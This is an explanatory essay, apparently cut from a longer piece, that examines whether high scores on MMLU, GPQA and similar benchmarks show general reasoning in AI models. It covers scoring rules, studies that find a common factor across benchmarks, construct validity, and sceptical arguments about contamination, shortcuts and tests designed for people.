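# Do high benchmark scores show that AI models can reason? MMLU, medical diagnosis tests and what they measure

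## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They answer a question by continuing the text that contains it. One of the best-known benchmarks for these models is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2020, the best model its makers tested answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026) reports that current models score above 90% on MMLU, and other researchers have reported that models outscore doctors on written medical cases.

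Developers often present benchmark results as progress in reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) observes that in company announcements and technical reports, "reasoning performance" usually means the share of correct final answers. There is a long dispute over whether that share shows that a model can reason, and much of it concerns how the score is produced.

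### What MMLU contains

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because earlier tests had become too easy for the top models. These models passed the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and on the harder SuperGLUE about as quickly. Meanwhile, developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but hardly any benchmark tested what the models had learned about specialised topics.

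Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Formal logic and logical fallacies are included, but most of the others are ordinary academic or professional fields. The test itself uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 for each subject, and the rest serve for tuning and as worked examples. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the test, says a high score takes "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability".

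Here is an item of the MMLU type, invented for illustration:

> A rigid, sealed tank holds a gas at 300 kelvin. A heater raises the temperature to 600 kelvin. What happens to the pressure?
>
> (A) It halves. (B) It stays the same. (C) It doubles. (D) It quadruples.

The answer is C, since the pressure of an ideal gas at constant volume is proportional to its absolute temperature.

Blind guessing yields 25%. Workers without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is less reliable because no panel of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates where an exam published one (about 87% for medical licensing) and made an educated guess elsewhere. A model "above expert level" on MMLU has therefore scored higher than an estimate for a hypothetical person near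 the top of dozens of fields at once.

### How a model takes the test

Evaluators send the model a text called the prompt. In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then gives up to five example questions with their correct answers, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The examples show the model what form its answer should take, but they do not retrain it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them.

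A model's score depends partly on the rule used to determine its answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The original scoring rule compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives an example in which the model's most likely next word is "Zygote". The model is still marked correct under the original rule if the right letter is more likely than the other three, but it is marked wrong under a rule that requires it to write the letter. A third rule compares the probabilities of the complete answer texts. On the same questions, LLaMA-65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter and 48.8% under the full-text rule.

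Comparing probabilities is still common for models that have had only their first training on raw text, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), while evaluators of finished assistants usually match the written answer. Some evaluators have to use the written answer because several companies do not disclose the probabilities. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) tested 25 models with near-identical prompts, scored the letter each model wrote, and got scores up to five percentage points away from those the developers had published. They also point out that Google made an uneven comparison between Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04%, obtained with a special prompting method, and a GPT-4 score obtained with the ordinary method. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary method.

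Recent models typically write out some working and end with a line such as "Answer: C", from which a script extracts the letter. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less for these models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* varied the prompts and settings for an open OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance.

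The score is usually accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Guessing inflates it. If a model can answer a share *k* of four-option items and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to being able to answer only about a quarter of the items. The formula is crude because a model may rule out some options before guessing. Accuracy also carries sampling error. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is a quarter of a percentage point for 90% on MMLU but three points for 77% on GPQA-Diamond, a smaller test. A two-point lead on GPQA-Diamond may therefore be due to chance.

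### Chain of thought and reasoning models

The working that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, produced it by changing the worked examples in the prompt. An ordinary example gave only the answer to a sum about tennis balls, while theirs spelled out that five balls plus two cans of three make 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried. Accuracy did not improve when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, or gave the steps after the answer, which suggests that the content of the steps and their place before the answer both mattered.

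A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought without such examples because its developers have trained it to. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known one, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training in detail. The model generates 16 attempts at each training question, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes attempts like those that beat the group's average more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. During this training, an experimental version's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on the final answer and a prescribed layout, not on the quality of the reasoning steps.

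### Four claims that rest on one number

If a model gets the tank question and nine in ten of the others right, the most modest conclusion is that it knows the facts involved, for instance that pressure rises with temperature in a closed tank. MMLU suits this conclusion because Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure what models absorb from their training text. But a model that had stored the question with its answer could get it right without being able to use the fact in any other setting.

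People go further when they conclude that the model can solve problems of this kind. That conclusion covers questions that weren't on the test, such as one about a tank that cools or one whose volume also changes. Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, try to estimate this "generalized accuracy" from the results on particular items. The estimate depends on how well those items represent the wider set of problems. Exams that forbid calculators, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

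People also infer that the model can reason in general, including in areas the test did not cover, and that it can do the job of an engineer or a doctor. But an engineer at work isn't given four options to choose from, and the hard part may be noticing that a tank is dangerous in the first place. Carrying test performance over to the work itself is called transfer. When o1 outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI cautioned in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the result does not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

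Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others. A model might do a narrow job well without any general ability to reason, and a model that reasons well might fail MMLU because it doesn't know enough facts.

### What "general reasoning" could mean

General reasoning here means the ability to draw correct conclusions from given information across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers agree on the core of this definition but differ over how much else it should include. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning broadly as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. They distinguish reasoning performance, which is how often the conclusions are right, from reasoning behaviour, which is how the system reaches them.

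Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search through intermediate steps in which what to do next and when to stop both depend on what the search has found so far. They distinguish it from memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before, and from what they call comprehension, a learned association that survives rewording but involves no chain of steps. One of their examples is a real MMLU item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. To answer it, a person needs only to know the term "appeal to ignorance", which they could hardly derive. The invented tank question is less clear-cut. A model could recall a near-identical textbook exercise, associate doubled temperature with doubled pressure, or work the answer out from the gas law, and its answer of C would not show which it had done.

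A model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning, and accuracy records only whether the answer is correct. Researchers who use accuracy often acknowledge this. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes in a footnote that its measure cannot distinguish valid steps from luck or a faulty path. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led one model to correct answers on GSM8K, and found the logic and mathematics sound in all but two. That is reassuring for GSM8K, where the answer is a number and hard to reach by accident. MMLU questions have only four options, so flawed reasoning is more likely to produce a correct answer by chance.

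The process matters because a sound method should keep working on problems outside the test, while a shortcut may not. Checking it is laborious because a hard problem has so many valid solution paths that nobody can list the correct steps in advance, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A written chain of thought may also be a rationalization with little connection to the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens and propose altering a step that ought to matter to see whether the answer changes. They would count a chain as good evidence of reasoning only if it passes this check and its steps are correct.

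### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, because they cannot measure intelligence or personality directly. They call such an abstract quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to benchmarks by tracing a chain from the phenomenon of interest to a task, a metric and finally a claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about extending the result to "logical reasoning".

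For the review, 29 experts read papers on 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the figures describe academic practice.

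Such evidence can take several forms, such as showing that the items cover the whole ability or that scores predict performance elsewhere. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concentrates on correlations. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and the pattern should be distinguishable from the pattern for a different ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) first calls for a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable results, and acknowledges that building one is the main difficulty. A theory is needed to explain what correlated benchmarks have in common, and correlations are needed to test it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is more critical than either paper and calls many existing benchmarks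 "largely useless" for lack of such evidence.

There are three positions on these questions. Some researchers hold that scores track a general ability, and point to the way results on very different benchmarks rise together. Sceptics hold that the scores do not show general reasoning, because memory, association and features of the test can produce the same correct answers. Others hold that a score supports a claim about reasoning or clinical work only if someone has validated that claim separately.

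## The case that benchmark scores track a general ability

A model's score on law exams is a good guide to how well it writes code, which would not be true if a benchmark measured nothing beyond its own questions. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median for pairs from the same subject area differed from the median for pairs from different areas by only 0.11.

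In 1904 Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Their scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a single quantity behind them, general intelligence or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human scores, and that *g* predicts job performance, education and health. By the same argument, a general ability in AI models would explain all their benchmark scores at once. Anyone who attributes high scores to memorised questions or shortcuts needs a separate explanation for each benchmark, and must also explain why the same models keep scoring highest.

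### How to extract a common factor

A common factor is a single underlying quantity that statistically accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The calculation starts from a table of models and benchmarks, like this invented one:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
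| D | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first step puts the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its spread. All three columns have a mean of 60 and the same spread, so subtracting 60 is enough. The second step correlates each pair of columns. For mathematics and law, the products of the deviations are 400, 0, 0, −100 and 400, which add up to 700. The squared deviations in either column add up to 1,000, so the correlation is 700/1,000, or 0.7. The other two pairs also have a correlation of 0.7.

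The last step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that reproduces as much of the table's variation as possible. Because the three correlations are equal, the best weights are equal too, and the weighted sum amounts to each model's average. The squared deviations in the table add up to 3,000. When every score is replaced with its model's average, they add up to 2,400, so this one number per model accounts for 80% of the variation.

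With real data the correlations differ, and a computer finds the weights using a method called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is a similar method that includes a separate error term for each benchmark. It treats a model's score on benchmark *i* as *l*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ, where *f* is the model's level on the common factor, *l*ᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and *e*ᵢ covers anything specific to the benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. Principal component analysis has no such term, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in its components.

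An 80% share is less conclusive than it sounds. If every pair of *K* benchmarks correlates at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*, so even three unrelated benchmarks would give 33%. Models B, C and D have the same average, although each is the best of the three at a different subject. Without A and E, every correlation in the table would be −0.5. The common factor exists here only because one model is bad at everything and another is good at everything.

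### What the studies found

Burnell and colleagues (2023) made the first such analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three correlated factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit fell short of the usual standards in social science, as they expected with so few models.

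In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a far larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. Removing redundant models cut the sample from 3,862 to 591. The scores fit a structure with one factor behind every test, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They did not fit the structure the researchers tried first, which was taken from research on people and had separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

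Other studies have found a dominant factor with different models and tests. They include *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
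| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four shares are well above what unrelated benchmarks would give (20% for five). But Krakauer's sample runs from Llama 2, a 2023 model, to reasoning models such as o1, and scores on all five benchmarks rose steeply over that time. Like the invented table, the sample therefore mixes very weak and very strong models. When Krakauer split the models by period and used four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, too few to establish a decline.

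The number of factors also varies from study to study. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and concluded that a few factors, rather than one, capture most of the structure. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project whose developers prefer to define abilities in advance, attributes such disagreements to changing samples of models and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow. It adds that one to three underlying abilities are hard to reconcile with the "jagged" profile of current models, which excel at some tasks and do poorly at others that look similar.

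### Predicting scores that were left out

A factor might merely summarise the tests it was derived from. Using it to predict scores on other tasks is a stricter check, and Ruan and colleagues set out to do this. Researchers had long used scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the amount of computation used to train it. But performance improves with computation at a different rate in each family of models, so a scaling law is often based on only three to five models from one family.

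Ruan and colleagues' "observational" scaling laws use benchmark scores in place of computation, so they can pool all the model families. The method reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three principal components, *s*₁ to *s*₃, which together accounted for 97% of the variation. It then predicts the score on a new task as σ(β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + β₃*s*₃ + α), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α and the βs are constants fitted to the task. The team fitted the curves on weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones. The predictions were more accurate than those based on computation or model size, and they worked even for some tasks on which abilities had seemed to appear suddenly in large models.

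*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, repeated the exercise with 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns left out one task at a time and derived five components from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the curve to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task and used it to predict the top 20%. The mean squared error, on a scale that straightens the S-curve, was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions from the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values).

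This is better evidence for a general ability than any share of variance, because the other 18 tasks gave information about a model that its size did not. Accuracy varied, though, with an error of about 0.1 for questions about a table of penguins and about 10 for working out when a person was free. All 19 tasks also came from one collection and used multiple-choice scoring, so some of the ability shared across tasks may have been skill with the format.

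### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they get nearly everything right, and newer models may never take it. Epoch AI's index therefore combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method places each model's capability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* on one scale. The expected score is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the logistic function and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one for which α(*C* − *D*) is 2 should score 88%. The method fits these values to the known scores. It can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, provided that a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

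The index correlates strongly with the individual benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.90, but Epoch AI notes that this is expected because the index is calculated from them. The size of a gap between scores is harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The spacing on both scales depends on the statistical model.

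Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index to find what a single number misses. The first component explains about half the variation, less than in the studies above, and every benchmark has a positive weight on it. Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from models with similar scores, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

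The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on each ability in turn. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence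 for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

### Todd's inference from scores to reasoning

Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Teaching AI to reason*, uses benchmark scores, without any factor analysis, to argue against the popular view of AI as a chatbot that matches patterns and cannot think. In mid-2023, GPT-4 did barely better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The later o1, which Todd describes as the older GPT-4o with reinforcement learning on top, got about 70% right, roughly the level of people with doctorates in the field. OpenAI's next model, o3, reportedly solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems on which earlier models had scored close to zero. It also did well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose creator, François Chollet, had doubted that language models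 really reason.

Todd argues that reinforcement learning caused the jump by teaching the model to reason. DeepSeek's model backtracks from mistakes and considers several hypotheses in the chains of thought it displays, which seems to confirm this. Todd concludes that the same method, on a much larger scale, could take models from "PhD-level reasoning" to researcher level. Todd forecast that AI would probably answer researcher-level questions in mathematics and science within two years, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that had long been open.

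The comparison between o1 and the model it was developed from is the strongest part of the argument because it points to a cause, which a correlation between benchmarks cannot do. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the early reasoning models improved about as much on GPQA and two mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the pre-training computation.

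Todd's argument is weaker on whether the ability is general. He says that reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, coding and science, and nearly all the benchmarks in the article come from those fields. For other fields, the article cites one person's report that o1 had become better at legal reasoning. Discussing another hard test, Todd also concedes that developers choose questions that existing models fail, so the first model of a new type tends to show a jump in scores.

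### Size, training and shared data

A sceptic could accept all these correlations but argue that the common factor is just model size, since larger models do better on almost everything. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's, size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will show inflated correlations, because models released far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test.

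Kearns built the "structured capabilities" model to separate size from ability. In ordinary factor analysis, the factors are free to absorb the effect of size. Observational scaling laws have the same problem, and they also leave no room for measurement error. The structured model works in two stages:

- Each of a model's capabilities equals *w* log *n* + ε, where *n* is its number of parameters, *w* is the effect of size on that capability, and ε is whatever size does not explain.
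- Each task score depends on the capabilities through an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of blind guessing, with a separate error term for the task.

An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the factors explained. The structured model split this into factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%, plus two minor ones. Kearns concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

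The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split the dominant factor in nearly the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the change came from the curve. Size accounted for a little under half of the variation in the original dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the correlation unexplained. The structured model also lets its factors correlate, so a broader ability could lie behind them, as in the standard hierarchy of human abilities.

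The model had a better balance of fit and simplicity on two standard measures. Its average error on left-out tasks was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The remaining correlation of 0.48 does not prove a general ability either. Kearns controlled only for the number of parameters, and two models with the same number can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. Even a perfect control would leave the result open to interpretation. If larger models are better at everything because size gives them a general ability, then size is the cause of that ability rather than a rival explanation. Ilić and Gignac make a similar comparison with the density of neurons in human brains.

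Shared training data is a more serious rival explanation. Krakauer points out that all these models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers tune them with the known benchmarks in mind. Either could make scores rise together without any common mechanism. Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman in 1916, arguing that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark they cannot have seen, to check whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders rarely know what a model has seen, but newly written arithmetic tests come close to this check.

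### Whether the tests work the same way for people and models

A general factor is appealing in large part because *g* predicts how people do at work and in education. That evidence carries over to models only if the tests measure the same thing in models as in people, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that there is no reason to assume this. Test designers work out what a score means from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which does not include language models. The trait may not exist in the same form in a system without a body or a social life.

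If a test works the same way for models and people, models should struggle with the questions that people find hard and choose the same wrong options. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers on reading, history and economics questions, and found only a weak match, though it was slightly better in reading. Neither choosing smaller models nor adjusting how evenly the models spread their probabilities over the options made the answers human enough.

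Exam designers have a more exact tool, differential item functioning, which finds questions that one group answers better than another even when both have the same overall ability. Such questions make it harder to measure both groups on one scale. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, applies the method to chatbots and people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a scale problem of this kind that arose when human baselines were added to Epoch AI's index. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty value suits both, and the paper tries four skill axes instead.

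If models' abilities were structured differently from people's, a model's score on a medical licensing exam would lack the supporting evidence that the same score has for a human candidate. Models might still be able to reason in their own way.

### Whether the common factor is reasoning

A common factor describes differences between models. It would not change if every model in a table gained ten points on every test, and it cannot show that an ability is missing from all of them. It can therefore support the claim that one model is generally better than another, but not that either has reached some level of reasoning.

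Finding a common factor also doesn't establish what ability it reflects. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac interpreted their factor as achievement rather than general intelligence, because it resembled crystallised intelligence and there was little sign of fluid intelligence.

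Some reasoning tests correlate especially well with each other, which is some evidence of a distinct reasoning ability. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor covered the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, although it also included BBQ, a test of social bias. The third factor in Kearns's structured model was strongly associated with tasks that require tracking changes over several steps, and it appeared mainly in the largest AI models. Total scores may be too coarse to show whether reasoning is a distinct ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, looks for the capabilities behind individual questions.

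In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, MMLU had about the same weight on the first component as the other four. The second component, which accounted for 7% of the variation, separated GPQA and MATH from a coding test and the easier arithmetic of GSM8K. MMLU's weight there was 0.04, against −0.56 for GPQA and 0.62 for GSM8K. In this small sample, models with high MMLU scores were good overall, but the score barely indicated whether a model was unusually good at the harder problems.

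## The case that scores do not show general reasoning, or show it only with further proof

Correlations between benchmarks can show that one model is generally better than another. People who quote an MMLU score usually want to make the stronger claim that the model reasons well. Some critics hold that no benchmark could support this claim, because a fixed set of questions cannot represent a general ability. Others hold that a benchmark could support it if researchers produced evidence for every step between the score and the claim. Both groups reject most of what people now conclude from scores.

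### The objection to "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book. In the book, the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors.

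Raji and colleagues think AI researchers are wrong to treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. Their main examples are GLUE, a set of language tasks, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers chose the tasks in each without a theory showing that those tasks together make up language understanding or vision. A score therefore describes how a model does on the chosen tasks, even if people call the benchmark general. Researchers who compete on a benchmark also tune their methods to its particular contents.

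The contents of well-known benchmarks look arbitrary. Of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's main contest, 90 are dog breeds that the organisers added to make it harder, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Tom Sühr and colleagues note in *Position*. If the overall score is a simple average over questions, a gain of ten percentage points in law raises it by about 1.25 points, while the same gain in chemistry raises it by about 0.2. There is no obvious reason why law should count for six times as much as chemistry in a measure of reasoning.

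This objection doesn't depend on which models take the test, so progress since 2021 has not weakened it. But it applies more to claims about general reasoning than to claims about narrow tasks. A test of 100 words can estimate how many words a person knows if the tester draws them at random from a dictionary, because the dictionary lists everything the test has to represent. A benchmark could likewise represent all logic puzzles of a certain form and length, but no such list exists for reasoning in general. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for well-specified tasks and recommend using other methods alongside them, such as audits and tests designed to find failures.

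In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns suggests that even if every mathematics benchmark has faults, many separate measurements should together give a better estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. Averaging cancels faults that vary from one benchmark to the next, but it leaves the faults they share. Benchmarks have a lot in common, since models have often been trained on material similar to the questions, and most questions have one short answer that is easy to mark.

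### Fodor's three premises

James Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) is partly a reply to Todd's argument that reinforcement learning had taught models to reason. It concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot establish general reasoning, because developers treat benchmarks as targets, a task that requires intelligence in people may not require it in machines, and models that score well often fail when the task changes slightly.

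The premise about targets applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Fodor compares it with coaching for intelligence tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks. The effect could be larger for models, because developers can adapt the training data, the design and the settings to a particular test. In one experiment, training on the practice portions of question-answering and comprehension benchmarks doubled models' performance, and training on some benchmarks lowered their scores on others.

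Goodhart's law is about the people who build models, so it applies to this year's models as much as to GPT-4. It should inflate scores most on an old public benchmark such as MMLU, whose questions may have been in the model's training data, and least on problems written after the model was finished.

The second premise comes from the history of AI. Chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy! demand intelligence from people, yet computers mastered them without any wider ability. Fodor concludes that designers cannot assume a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. FrontierMath, for instance, describes its problems as demanding deep understanding and creative insight. That may be true for mathematicians, but the answers are numbers, and a model might reach them through complicated rules of thumb.

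This premise concerns what test designers have to demonstrate, so it doesn't depend on the model either. But it is a weaker reason for doubt than it was in early 2025. A chess program could only play chess, whereas the same language model can write code, summarise a contract and do mathematics, so a separate trick for each task is a less natural explanation of its abilities. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had long been open. These had no answer key, and a proof has to be right at every step.

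The evidence for the third premise is the most dated. Fodor drew it largely from studies of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 3 and BERT (a Google model from 2018), all of which developers have since replaced. GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions of a test about other people's false beliefs, and nearly 100% on slightly different versions. On a logic problem, its accuracy fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and changed the order of the premises. Other studies reordered the answer options in multiple-choice tests or changed the numbers in arithmetic problems.

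Fodor also questioned whether a chain of thought is evidence of reasoning. When researchers inserted a mistake near the start of the chain, models still gave the same answer more than 60% of the time on seven of eight tasks. In another study, training a Llama model to write out steps raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%. With meaningless filler in place of the steps, accuracy was 94%. Wei and colleagues had found that rows of dots did not help, but they only prompted their models, whereas the Llama model was specially trained. Both results concern fairly simple tasks that a model may be able to do without writing anything down, so they are weaker evidence about problems that take thousands of words of working.

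The only reasoning model in this evidence was o1-preview, an early version of o1. Fodor acknowledged that reasoning models were too new to have been thoroughly evaluated, but argued that they would continue to imitate the steps of reasoning without learning the structure of problems. AI models have solved open problems, which counts against this argument, at least in mathematics.

In an older experiment, researchers trained BERT on logic puzzles generated by one random procedure, and it solved new puzzles from the same procedure almost perfectly. They then used a different procedure to draw puzzles from the same range of possibilities. A person would hardly have noticed the change, but BERT's accuracy fell, and on the harder puzzles it was close to chance. BERT had relied on statistical regularities in the way the first procedure built its puzzles. Any set of examples contains such regularities,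 so any model's high score on questions that closely resemble its training data cannot show whether it reasoned or relied on them.

Some newer evidence supports the third premise. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) mainly argues that models do form abstractions from meaning, but it also describes tasks in invented languages that proved difficult for models with strong results on established reasoning benchmarks. The paper rejects the explanation that the new tasks measure something other than reasoning, because such abstraction is part of most things people call reasoning. It favours the explanation that some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. Another possibility is that a model reasons well in English and badly in a language it has never encountered, as many people would.

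### Tests made for people

In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They therefore want researchers to stop treating models' results on such tests as measurements of human traits, and to develop tests specifically for AI.

Personality tests show how easily the practice can mislead. Suppose a test asks for agreement from 1 to 5 with "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet", and reverses the score on the second statement. A model that answers 4 to both scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, an average of 3. Human averages on one widely used test range from about 2.9 to 3.7, depending on the trait, so the model would look like a typical person even though its answers contradict each other. Sühr has observed this pattern in real models.

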